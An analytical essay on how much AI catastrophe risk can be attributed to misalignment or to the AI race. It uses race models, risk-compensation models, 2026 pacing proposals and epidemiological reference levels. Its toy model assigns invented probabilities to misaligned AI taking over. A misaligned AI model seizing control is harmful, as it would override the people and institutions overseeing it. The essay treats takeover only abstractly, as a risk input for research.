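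This is the best case for treating misalignment as a definite cause. Differences between routes to alignment don't arise, because nobody has to discover anything, and questions about adoption, cost and timing are settled, because every model is aligned from the start at no expense. After years without trouble, people might trust AI with more power or race harder to build it, but they would do so because the models were aligned, so these responses are part of the effect of removing misalignment.

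Operators' intentions may sometimes be too unclear for Lady Nature to follow, but this may not change estimates of catastrophic risk much, because those depend mainly on flagrant departures from what operators intended. Carlsmith gives the example of a company whose written rules imply that its AI should lie in some situation the company never thought about, such as questioning by a terrorist. It can be hard to say what the company intended there. But if the rules accidentally implied that the AI should kill everyone, the company clearly wouldn't have meant it.

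Another objection is that changing a model's aims may also change its skills. A model that always lets its operators correct it might be worse at long projects than one that resists interruption. Lady Nature would then have to make some models less capable, or find a way to restore the lost ability. That would complicate the intervention, but a forecaster could still specify which she does.

The harder problem is that "misalignment" can refer to several things, just as "total cholesterol" includes both LDL and HDL. Anyone who imagines alignment being solved has to specify whether a model obeys its developer or its user when they disagree, and whether it refuses gravely harmful orders from either. If it obeys everyone, terrorists get capable assistants. If it refuses such orders, solving alignment also removes some misuse. This ambiguity remains even if we imagine changing nothing except alignment,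 because we still have to choose which kind of alignment we mean. The forecaster who put the remaining risk at 5% may have imagined models that refuse such orders, while the one who said 15% may have imagined models that obey them.

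## What "if there were no AI race" could mean

A race needs at least two developers. Each has to mind the other winning and think the other is close enough to do it, and cutting safety has to save time. If any of these conditions disappears, nobody has a reason to give up safety for speed, but the worlds that result can be very different. Someone who says "if there were no AI race" might mean any of these:

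- Only one developer is left, because the others went bankrupt, a government shut them down or a stronger country defeated them. Nobody can overtake this developer, but nobody can stop it from using AI to take power either.
- The rivals merge into one project. They pool their safety researchers, but they also pool their power, so outsiders depend on the owners' goodwill as they would with a monopoly.
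- The rivals sign an agreement about speed or safety and can verify that everyone keeps it. They may distrust each other as much as before, and the race could restart if the inspections stop.
- One side pauses and the others carry on.
- The rivals mind losing less, perhaps because each expects the winner to share the benefits. There are still several developers, and terrorists could still misuse what any of them sells.
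- The rivals know less about each other's progress. Their hostility remains, and secrecy makes it harder for them to reach an agreement.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that can quantify the risk in several of these worlds. Each team has a random capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

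A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the model, the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can finish first only by going just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with probability s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the laggard values that success at 1 − e. So the laggard accepts defeat as long as:

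s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to:

s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level, s, to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ ÷ e), capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If the enmity is 1/2, its safety level is 0.4 and the risk is 60%.

The overall risk is an average over all possible leads. If every capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, small leads are more common than large ones, and a lead of Δ has probability density 2(1 − Δ). Multiplying this by the risk at each lead and integrating gives:

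Enmity 1: ∫ (1 − Δ) × 2(1 − Δ) dΔ, from 0 to 1, = 2/3

Enmity 1/2: ∫ (1 − 2Δ) × 2(1 − Δ) dΔ, from 0 to 1/2, = 5/12

The second integral stops at 1/2 because a leader with a bigger lead is completely safe. A team with no rivals gains nothing by cutting safety, so it chooses s = 1 and the risk is zero. (The paper's general formula would give 1/2 for one team at enmity 1, but it uses the gap to a runner-up, and a lone team has none.)

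If "no race" means that the two teams merge, the share of risk attributed to the race is 100%. If it means that they are half as hostile, the share is (2/3 − 5/12) ÷ 2/3, or 37.5%.

An agreement can also reduce the risk to zero if both teams promise complete safety and keep the promise. A weaker agreement would reduce it less. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model. If the regulator enforces a minimum safety level of 1/2 and the enmity is 1, the laggard will drop to the minimum, so the leader can win with a safety level of 1/2 + Δ, up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over the possible leads gives a risk of 5/24.

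| Change from two teams at enmity 1 | Risk after the change | Attributed share |
|---|---|---|
| The teams merge | 0% | 100% |
| Both keep a promise of complete safety | 0% | 100% |
| A regulator enforces a safety level of at least 1/2 | 21% | 69% |
| Enmity falls by half | 42% | 37.5% |

A pause by one side can raise or lower the risk. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4 at enmity 1, so the risk is 60%. If the leader pauses long enough to cut its lead by 0.3, the risk rises to 90%. If the laggard pauses and falls another 0.3 behind, the risk drops to 30%. The attributed share is −50% for the leader's pause and 50% for the laggard's.

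### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know less. With two teams and capabilities between 0 and 1, their formulas give these risks:

| What the teams know | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50% | 0% |

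The risk is always lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has only a vague idea of what it would gain by cutting safety, but it knows that doing so would make its own AI more dangerous if it won. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. This level of ignorance seems less realistic for companies that publish test scores with every new model.

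"If the rivals knew less about each other" could therefore mean a change that raises or lowers the risk. At enmity 1/2, the risk with two teams rises from 42% to 56% if they no longer know each other's capabilities but still know their own. If they don't know their own either, the risk falls to zero.

*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager 2024) notes that a state may cut safety because it overestimates its rival, while one that learns it is far behind may give up. In its model, telling states about their rivals' capabilities reduces the risk unless a small lead almost decides the race. So it isn't safe to conclude from the 2013 model that secrecy helps.

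More teams usually mean more danger. If every team knows every team's capability and the enmity is 1, the risk with n teams is n ÷ (n + 1), or 5/6 with five teams. Merging the five teams into two would remove only a fifth of that risk, while merging them into one would remove all of it.

As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than skimping on safety. If capabilities range from 0 to 6 and the enmity is 1/2, for example, the formulas give a risk of about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two. Someone who wants fewer developers needs to establish that we are not in this situation.

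### Concentrated power and other omissions

The 100% share for a merger depends on the model's definition of disaster. Under that definition, a team that builds a working AI and uses it to rule the world has succeeded.

Suppose that a successful winner seizes power 10% of the time if it still has rivals and 50% of the time if it has none, and that we count this as a catastrophe. With two teams at enmity 1, the risk is now 2/3 + 1/3 × 10%, or 70%. A merger reduces it to 50%, while halving the enmity reduces it to 47.5%. The merger therefore removes 29% of the risk instead of 100%, and halving the enmity removes 32% instead of 37.5%. The two percentages for seizing power are invented, but anyone who attributes all the risk to racing because a monopoly could be careful is in effect assuming that both are zero.

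The model also assumes that any team can make its system completely safe if it is willing to go slowly. A lone developer might take every precaution it knew of and still cause a disaster, because nobody yet knew how to align its system. Ending the race would then help only if the developer used the extra time to learn how to align it.

Armstrong and colleagues list several other simplifications. They assume, for example, that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, that nobody is uncertain about how safe a project is, and that no team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. The LessWrong reader pointed out that some safety work might also make AI more effective, in which case a team that skimped on it would fall behind. If this were true of most safety work, rivals could compete as fiercely as ever without much extra danger, and "no race" might be the wrong thing to hope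 for.

### When safer technology increases the risk

Teams in the 2013 model can't wait until they understand the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, adds this option in a model of two states. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Its knowledge may grow between periods, and once it reaches the highest level, it can deploy the technology without risk. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's utility by e, which is less than 1.

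Improving safety may not make such a race less dangerous. If a powerful version becomes somewhat safer, states that had avoided it may decide to use it. This is called risk compensation, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster.

Suppose the states are level, the enmity is 0.3, and each state has a 25% chance per period of reaching the highest level. An attempt with the weaker version wins 45% of the time, causes a disaster 5% of the time and otherwise does nothing. An attempt with the strongest version does nothing only 5% of the time, so it nearly always ends in victory or disaster. These are settings that Stafford and colleagues use for one of their charts. Working through the model gives the following results, where each row is an equilibrium:

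| Disaster risk per attempt with the strongest version | What both states deploy | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | The weaker version | 9% |
| 22% | The strongest version | 23% |
| 16% | The strongest version | 17% |
| 8% | The strongest version | 8% |

When the risk per attempt is 22%, the states can both hold back. If safety researchers reduce that risk to 16%, holding back is no longer an equilibrium, because each state would do better by switching to the strongest version. The chance of disaster then nearly doubles, from 9% to 17%. The research leaves the states better off than before only if it reduces the risk per attempt to about 8%.

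Major powers have held back from using fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, according to Stafford and colleagues. Partial safety improvements might persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough to use. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until these reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer. However, if states are so hostile that they would deploy the most powerful version anyway, making that version safer reduces the danger.

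They also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A laggard that hates losing and has a fair chance of winning with poorly understood technology may gamble on it, and the leader may then take more risks to finish first. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. But a laggard that is far behind, or doesn't mind losing much, will usually wait rather than gamble, and the risk rises as it catches up. So a world in which one side had pulled far ahead wouldn't necessarily be safer.

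Less enmity never increases the risk in the 2013 model or the lowest equilibrium risk in the later one. "Rivals who mind losing less" is therefore the version of "no race" that the two models support most consistently, though it often removes only part of the risk.

### Races that people expect

Two rows of the table above describe states with the same technology and enmity, and differ only in what each state expects the other to do. A state that expects restraint loses about 0.22 on average by holding back and 0.23 by deploying its strongest version, so it holds back. If it expects its rival to go all out, it loses about 0.45 by holding back and 0.35 by going all out too. The chance of disaster is 9% when both expect restraint and 23% when both expect the other to go all out, so a change in expectations alone would remove 62% of the risk.

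This supports the view that talk of an AI race partly creates one. If American officials keep saying that China will stop at nothing to win, and Chinese officials say the same about America, each country has a reason to act as though the claim were true. This can happen even when the rival is far behind. Stafford and colleagues note that the United States went ahead with the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was developing one, though the German project never came close to succeeding.

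In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the AI company Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing towards it too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. If he is right, competition also improves safety somewhat, and a world without any competition would lose that benefit. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low to justify the race.

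Race talk can't explain the whole race, though. When the risk per attempt is 16%, going all out is the only equilibrium in the table, so reassuring speeches wouldn't change anything. Companies would also still compete for customers and investors if everyone stopped using the word "race". Someone who attributes part of the danger to race talk has to imagine a world where people expect others to show restraint and have an interest in showing it themselves.

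### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a short letter reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories write that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they want the ability to slow down but don't call for a pause.

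OpenAI employees disagree about slowing or stopping AI development. Micah Carroll mentions an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban, while a colleague who signs as viemccoy opposes stopping. Dean Ball says only that there should be a plan in case a slowdown becomes necessary. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complains that the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer to today's hacking incidents or to AI replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the ambiguity is deliberate and wise.

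He is probably right for the letter's purpose, because people who want different agreements can all use better verification methods and don't have to choose an agreement before asking for them. But nobody could estimate from the letter alone how much risk "pacing" would remove, because the word covers everything from a slightly later release to a ban.

Amodei was more specific in September, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every leading company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with other governments. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used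 it for alignment. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced.

Amodei doesn't want China to overtake America and its allies during the slowdown, so he also supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China. His proposal would reduce racing between American companies, but it is also meant to preserve or increase America's lead over China. It is neither a merger nor a worldwide agreement, and it might increase enmity. In the 2013 model, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 at enmity 0.5 has a safety level of 0.4. If chip restrictions raised its lead to 0.3 and enmity to 0.75, its safety level would still be 0.4. The restrictions would make this leader safer only if they increased its lead by a larger percentage than they increased enmity.

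The Chinese response suggests that this concern is real. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto quotes the state newspaper *Global Times*, which described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. He also reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race between unregulated companies is dangerous but objects to letting those companies manage how it ends. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown arranged by the leading companies might lock in their lead and give them even more power over everyone else. Government limits on the same companies could produce the same delay with less of that danger, so a forecaster should specify who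 sets the pace as well as how slow it is.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily to follow them. He also argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI.

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on much less than a slowdown. At a summit in September, they agreed to continue talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to warn each other about accidents, but not to govern AI together. One pointed out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. Before the leaders met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also planned to exchange methods for testing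 advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

At that meeting in Shenzhen, President Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might restrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, and America had tightened its technology restrictions days earlier (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

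These measures could prevent a war that starts with a misunderstood accident, and regular contact might reduce enmity. Sharing test methods could make AI safer, though in Stafford and colleagues' model a small improvement in safety can encourage riskier deployment. None of the measures limits how fast either country develops AI, so both governments could carry them out in full and keep racing.

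## How the attributed share changes with the intervention

A small model can compare versions of "alignment solved" and "no race". In this model, misaligned AI has a 12% chance of taking over, and misuse has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. These numbers, like all the others in the model, are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

The two dangers are independent, so the chance of escaping both is 0.88 × 0.95, or 0.836. The total risk is what remains:

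1 − (1 − 0.12) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.164

This is 16.4% rather than 17% because both dangers strike in 0.6% of futures, which count only once.

Each version changes one or both of the starting probabilities, and the same formula gives the risk after the change. Suppose only some developers adopt a costly alignment method, and this halves the takeover risk without changing the misuse risk. The combined risk is then 1 − 0.94 × 0.95, or 10.7%, and the attributed share is (16.4 − 10.7) ÷ 16.4, or 35%.

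| Version | Takeover | Misuse | Total risk | Attributed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual world | 12% | 5% | 16.4% | |
| *Alignment solved* | | | | |
| Ideal removal of misalignment | 0% | 5% | 5.0% | 70% |
| A costly method that some adopt | 6% | 5% | 10.7% | 35% |
| Obedient systems | 0% | 10% | 10.0% | 39% |
| Systems that refuse grave harm | 0% | 2% | 2.0% | 88% |
| A partial method that speeds deployment | 10% | 8% | 17.2% | −5% |
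| *No race* | | | | |
| A verified pause | 6% | 5% | 10.7% | 35% |
| One dominant developer | 6% | 9% | 14.5% | 12% |
| An agreement with shared safety work | 4% | 4% | 7.8% | 52% |

Ideal removal, the kind of change Lady Nature could make, leaves the misuse risk at 5%. Obedient systems never take over either, but they give capable help to anyone who wants a pathogen or a coup, so the misuse risk doubles to 10%. Ending takeover removes 11.4 percentage points of risk, but the extra misuse adds back 5. Systems that refuse gravely harmful orders instead lower the misuse risk to 2%, which comes from people who disguise their requests or disable the refusals.

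The partial method leads to risk compensation, because developers release the somewhat safer systems sooner. The takeover risk falls only to 10%, and the misuse risk rises to 8% because more people have powerful AI. The negative share means that this change would make the world slightly more dangerous, not that misalignment protects anyone.

All three versions of "no race" give researchers more time to work on alignment. In the version with a dominant developer, though, no rival can stop that developer from using AI to seize power, which counts as misuse in the model. Under the agreement, developers share what they learn about misalignment and misuse, so both become less likely.

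If obedience and refusal each changed the misuse risk by only half as much, the gaps between the shares would narrow but remain, with a share of 54% for obedient systems and 79% for refusing systems. The assumption that takeover and misuse are independent matters less. If they never happened in the same future, the total risk would be 17% and the share for ideal removal would be 71%. If misuse happened only in futures that also had a takeover, the total would be 12% and the share 58%.

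### Which cause accounts for more

People often use attributions to rank causes. With five versions of "alignment solved" and three of "no race", there are 15 ways to compare misalignment with racing. Misalignment has the larger share in nine of them, racing does in five, and the two tie in one.

Two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether misalignment or racing matters more. One who compares refusing systems with a dominant developer will attribute 88% of the risk to misalignment and 12% to racing. The other, comparing obedient systems with the agreement, will attribute 39% to misalignment and 52% to racing.

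The costly method and the verified pause are tied, since both lead to a 6% risk of takeover and a 5% risk of misuse. They could even produce the same world, if developers adopt the costly method because the pause gives them time for it. Yet the 35% is attributed to misalignment if the intervention is described as the costly method, and to racing if it is described as the pause.

### Reference levels in global health

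Researchers who compare health risks had to deal with the same problem. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much illness and early death is due to each of dozens of risk factors, from smoking to air pollution. To compare them, it needs a counterfactual for each one. Murray and Lopez (1999), in *On the comparable quantification of health risks*, called this choice "the critical step" and described four reference levels:

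- The theoretical minimum is the level of exposure with the lowest risk for the population, whether or not anyone could reach it.
- The plausible minimum is the lowest-risk level that people can imagine, even if it is unlikely or out of reach for now.
- The feasible minimum is a level that some population has actually achieved.
- The cost-effective minimum is the level that would result from using every measure that is worth its cost.

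Murray and Lopez recommended the plausible minimum, but the burden study later used the theoretical minimum. *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment* (Forouzanfar, Afshin and colleagues, 2016) explains that the theoretical minimum captures the largest burden attributable to a risk. The 2023 edition of the burden study still used it, according to *The burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors by voivodship in Poland*. One advantage is that nobody has to guess what governments could achieve.

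The theoretical minimum is easy to find for smoking, where it is zero. *Distribution of Major Health Risks* points out that zero is the wrong choice for BMI or cholesterol, since no living person has a BMI of zero. Plass, Hilderink and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, give 120 millimetres of mercury as the best level for systolic blood pressure, and say that the ideal amount of whole grains is much harder to justify. Each of these is at least a point on a scale, but there is no agreed scale for "alignment solved". In the model, risk is lowest with systems that refuse grave harm, and using them as the minimum gives a share of 88%. Someone who thinks that refusing orders is not part of alignment would use ideal removal instead and get 70%.

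Suppose a forecaster counts refusals as part of alignment. She can't imagine governments accepting AI systems that refuse their orders, or rivals sharing their safety research, so she excludes both from the plausible level. For the feasible level, she relies on other industries, where companies have often adopted safety measures unevenly and one company has sometimes dominated.

| Reference level | "Alignment solved" | Share | "No race" | Share |
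|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | Systems that refuse grave harm | 88% | An agreement with shared safety work | 52% |
| Plausible minimum | Obedient systems | 39% | A verified pause | 35% |
| Feasible minimum | A costly method that some adopt | 35% | One dominant developer | 12% |

Misalignment comes out ahead at every level. The levels stop her from comparing a perfect world without racing to a mediocre world where alignment is solved, but they make the comparison fairer only among people who agree about what is plausible. A colleague who can imagine rivals sharing safety research would put racing's plausible share at 52%, ahead of misalignment's 39%.

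Her feasible row is the weakest, because nobody has observed a population living with superintelligent AI. Health researchers, by contrast, have data from real populations. *Potential health gains and health losses in eleven EU countries* defines a feasible level of smoking as the rate in the best-performing country for each age and sex. One could similarly combine the best safety practices of several AI companies into a feasible set, but no one has observed how much catastrophic risk remains under it.

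The model contains no prices, so it can't identify a cost-effective level. Suppose a government will pay up to $50 billion for each percentage point of risk removed. The costly alignment method and a verified pause each remove 5.7 points, so they have the same attributed share. If the alignment method costs $200 billion, that is about $35 billion a point, and the government should pay for it. If the pause costs $1 trillion in delayed products and cures, that is about $175 billion a point, which is more than the government will pay.

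All four levels are minimums, and doing nothing is safer than the partial method, so the partial method never determines any of them. This is reasonable when the aim is to find out how much better things could be, but a report based on these levels won't show that trying to fix the cause could backfire.

Murray and Lopez also separate attributable burden from avoidable burden. Forouzanfar and colleagues describe attributable burden as the illness people would not have today if past exposure had been different, and avoidable burden as the future illness they could prevent by changing exposure now. The two can differ for the same risk factor. For example, smokers who quit may still have a higher risk than people who never smoked. The risk of an AI catastrophe is closer to avoidable burden because the catastrophe lies in the future. "If there had never been a race" might describe a much safer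 world than "if the race ended tomorrow", because ending the race would not erase the systems companies have already built or the suspicion between governments.

### A ranking that reversed

A study of breastfeeding in Nigeria shows that rankings can reverse in real data. Health authorities recommend that babies under six months have only breast milk, apart from medicines, but about 84% of those in the surveys it used had other things as well. In *Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding* (2018), Ogbo, Page and colleagues estimated how many of these cases would disappear if various risk factors were eliminated, then repeated the calculation with smaller changes that they considered feasible.

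| Risk factor | Share if it disappeared | Share under a feasible change |
|---|---|---|
| Mother has little or no education | 22.8% | 0.5% |
| Birth at home | 18.8% | 2.8% |
| No health professional at the birth | 16.6% | 2.3% |
| Few or no antenatal visits | 9.7% | 5.4% |

Antenatal care moves from last place to first, and education from first to last, so a health ministry that read only the first column might spend its breastfeeding budget on education. Household wealth had a share of 24.7%, but Ogbo and colleagues found no evidence on which to base a feasible change.

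The second column is less certain than the first. All of its 95% confidence intervals include zero, so the study can't establish that any of these feasible changes would help, let alone which would help most. The changes also differ greatly in size. Ogbo and colleagues assumed that the fraction of women with no antenatal care would fall from 22% to 5%, based on community programmes, but that the fraction with no schooling would fall only from 23% to 22%. If the fraction with no schooling also fell by 17 percentage points, because those women had completed primary school, the study's formula would give education a share of about 8%, again the largest.

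Their choice can still be reasonable, since schooling takes years and a clinic can open sooner. But the second ranking reflects both how much each factor matters and how much they thought people could change it. A similar comparison for AI would depend on whether the forecaster was more hopeful that engineers could solve alignment or that diplomats could prevent a race.

### Whether the spread is only uncertainty

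Forecasts of AI risk are very uncertain, so the spread in the model may look like more of that uncertainty. On this view, a forecaster who doesn't know whether aligned systems will be obedient, or how many developers will adopt them, should put wide error bars on her figure and narrow them as evidence comes in.

Error bars are the right tool when the intervention stays fixed. Under ideal removal, if she thinks the present risk of takeover could be from 6% to 18%, the share attributed to misalignment lies between 53% and 77%. Experiments on how training shapes the aims of AI systems might narrow the range of risk, and if they narrowed it to 12%, the share would be 70%.

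Even if evidence settled every number in the first table, the shares for misalignment would still run from −5% to 88% across the eight versions. She could not learn from an experiment which version people mean by "solved", so they would have to tell her, or she would have to choose one.

Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, made this point after researchers published conflicting estimates of deaths from obesity. She argued that better statistical models and data alone can't overcome the limits of such figures, and that researchers also have to discuss specific interventions and what each would cause.

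According to Plass and colleagues, the number of deaths attributed to fine particles in the five Nordic countries ranged from 1,800 to 18,000, depending on which curve researchers used to relate pollution to mortality. This tenfold difference is larger than many of the gaps in the AI model, but it reflects ordinary uncertainty about what polluted air does to people. Better studies of people who breathe fairly clean air could show which curve is closest to the truth, but no study of health effects could show whether "the effect of pollution" should mean a comparison with perfectly clean air or with the air under a stricter law.

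Published figures can mix both problems. The 2019 edition of the burden study estimated that the burden attributable to poor diet in 2017 was 29.7% lower than the previous edition had estimated. *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* gives three main reasons: researchers changed how they combined different ways of measuring diet, reviewed the evidence again, and adopted a new rule for choosing the ideal intake of healthy foods such as fruit and whole grains. The first two concern what people eat and what it does to them, while the third changes the diet used for comparison. A reader who saw only the lower total might think scientists had simply found bad diets to be less harmful.

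Evidence can sometimes remove the need to choose between versions. If experiments showed that obedient systems give criminals no more help than existing systems do, misuse would stay at 5%, and the attributed share would be 70% for obedient systems, as it is for ideal removal. Evidence might also show that a version is impossible, in which case it could be dropped.

### A range, an average or a named intervention

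One remedy is to report a range. In the model, misalignment accounts for −5% to 88% of the risk, and racing for 12% to 52%. This is honest but gives a funder little help. The ends of a range also depend entirely on the most extreme versions anyone lists, however unlikely.

A clearer definition can make the range more useful. If "solved" requires a takeover risk of zero, the costly and partial methods no longer qualify, and the range for misalignment's share of the risk narrows to 39–88%. Misalignment then accounts for at least a third of the risk, whether or not the systems are obedient.

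Another remedy is the weighted average that VanderWeele and Hernán described, with weights the forecaster chooses and states. The table below uses two sets of weights. The second set is for a funder who can't perform ideal removal and wouldn't want to promote the partial method or a monopoly.

| Version | Weight by likelihood | Weight by what a funder could promote |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal removal of misalignment | 0% | 0% |
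| A costly method that some adopt | 40% | 70% |
| Obedient systems | 30% | 20% |
| Systems that refuse grave harm | 10% | 10% |
| A partial method that speeds deployment | 20% | 0% |
| **Average share for misalignment** | **33%** | **41%** |
| A verified pause | 20% | 40% |
| One dominant developer | 50% | 0% |
| An agreement with shared safety work | 30% | 60% |
| **Average share for racing** | **29%** | **45%** |

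Misalignment ranks first with one set of weights and racing with the other. Stating the weights lets readers see why the ranking changes and substitute their own. Even then, the average isn't useful for every purpose. A government that has decided to negotiate a verified pause should use the 35% for that pause, not an average that includes the figure for a monopoly.

An average suits someone who, like the surgical patient, can't control which version she gets. A charity that funds basic alignment research may be in this position, since it can't control whether companies use the results to build obedient systems or ones that refuse.

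The third remedy is to name one intervention and give its share, for example "a verified pause would remove 35% of the risk". Epidemiologists have a similar measure, the impact fraction, for changes that don't completely remove a risk factor. *Pathway-specific population attributable fractions* gives the example of a cigarette tax that reduces the number of cigarettes people smoke by 5%. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* warns that figures based on eliminating a risk factor tend to make interventions look more effective than they would be, which is a practical reason to prefer estimates for a specific intervention.

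Naming the target may not be enough to define a counterfactual. *Nutritional Risk Profiles and Poor Self-Perceived Oral Health in Hungarian Adults* describes three counterfactuals: one in which everyone has at most one unfavourable nutritional factor, one in which nobody has three or more, and one in which everyone drinks enough water. Stating them separately is good practice because readers can see how ambitious each one is. But none of them specifies how people's habits would change, as Hernán and Taubman would want. Similarly, "every developer's systems refuse grave harm" doesn't specify whether a law, a treaty or a monopoly brought this about.

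Fully naming the intervention is the best of the three remedies when someone has a decision to make, because researchers can gather evidence about the intervention and critics can dispute a definite claim. However, the resulting share no longer measures the importance of the cause. Racing could be responsible for much more than the 35% figure for a pause if some other way of ending it would work better. Advocates can also choose whichever intervention makes their cause look largest. Giving two or three named interventions of similar ambition for each cause makes this harder.

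### When a vague claim is good enough

Some claims need no remedy because they are true in every version of the counterfactual. To test a claim, one can list the versions a well-informed person might have in mind and check whether the claim holds in each.

| Claim | Where it holds in the model |
|---|---|
| Solving alignment would leave some risk of catastrophe | 5 of 5 versions |
| Ending the race would reduce the risk | 3 of 3 versions |
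| Solving alignment would reduce the risk | 4 of 5 versions |
| Solving alignment would remove most of the risk | 2 of 5 versions |
| Ending the race would remove most of the risk | 1 of 3 versions |
| Misalignment accounts for more of the risk than racing | 9 of 15 comparisons |

Someone who accepts the model's numbers can make the first two claims without specifying anything further. The others need more detail. A count like "4 of 5" doesn't mean that solving alignment has an 80% chance of reducing the risk, because the versions aren't equally likely and someone could split one of them into two.

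A claim that holds for every version of the intervention on the list may still fail for one that was left out. In the 2013 race model, a pause by the leader alone made a disaster more likely, so the second claim fails if "ending the race" can mean that one side stops while the other continues. Its defender could fairly reply that a race hasn't ended while one side is still going at full speed, but she would then be specifying a version of the intervention.

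Adding a condition can often make a false claim true. In the model, misuse is the only danger left once takeover is impossible, and half of the actual risk is 8.2%. So misalignment accounts for most of the risk if solving it ends takeover and leaves misuse below 8.2%. That condition covers ideal removal, refusing systems and many versions that nobody has described, but it excludes obedient systems that raise misuse to 10%. People who disagree about the claim can then ask how much an obedient AI would help a criminal.

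## What surveys and conditional forecasts measure

Outside such models, estimates of AI risk come mostly from surveys and forecasting websites, where people sometimes give the risk of catastrophe "if alignment is solved". A forecaster may be picturing the worlds in which people solve alignment, or what would happen if an outside intervention solved it, whatever the rest of the world is like. The two risks differ if the things that help people solve alignment also protect them in other ways.

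Suppose the institutions that handle AI, such as governments and leading companies, are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Competent ones are better at solving alignment and at preventing other disasters.

| Institutions | Chance that they solve alignment | Risk of catastrophe if solved | Risk if not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| Incompetent | 20% | 15% | 50% |

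The risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8% with competent institutions and 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 50% = 43% with incompetent ones. The total risk is the average of these, 25.5%.

If a forecaster learns that people have solved alignment, she also learns something about the institutions. Competent ones solve it four times as often, so the chance that hers are competent rises from 50% to 80%. The conditional risk is therefore:

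P(catastrophe | solved) = 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%

If Lady Nature aligned every system overnight, the forecaster would learn nothing about the institutions, and the chance that they are competent would stay at 50%. The interventional risk is:

P(catastrophe | do(solved)) = 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% = 10%

The share of risk attributed to misalignment is 73% when calculated from the conditional risk and 61% when calculated from the interventional risk. Only the 61% figure measures how much solving alignment would reduce the risk. The 12-point difference arises because worlds where alignment is solved also tend to have better institutions.

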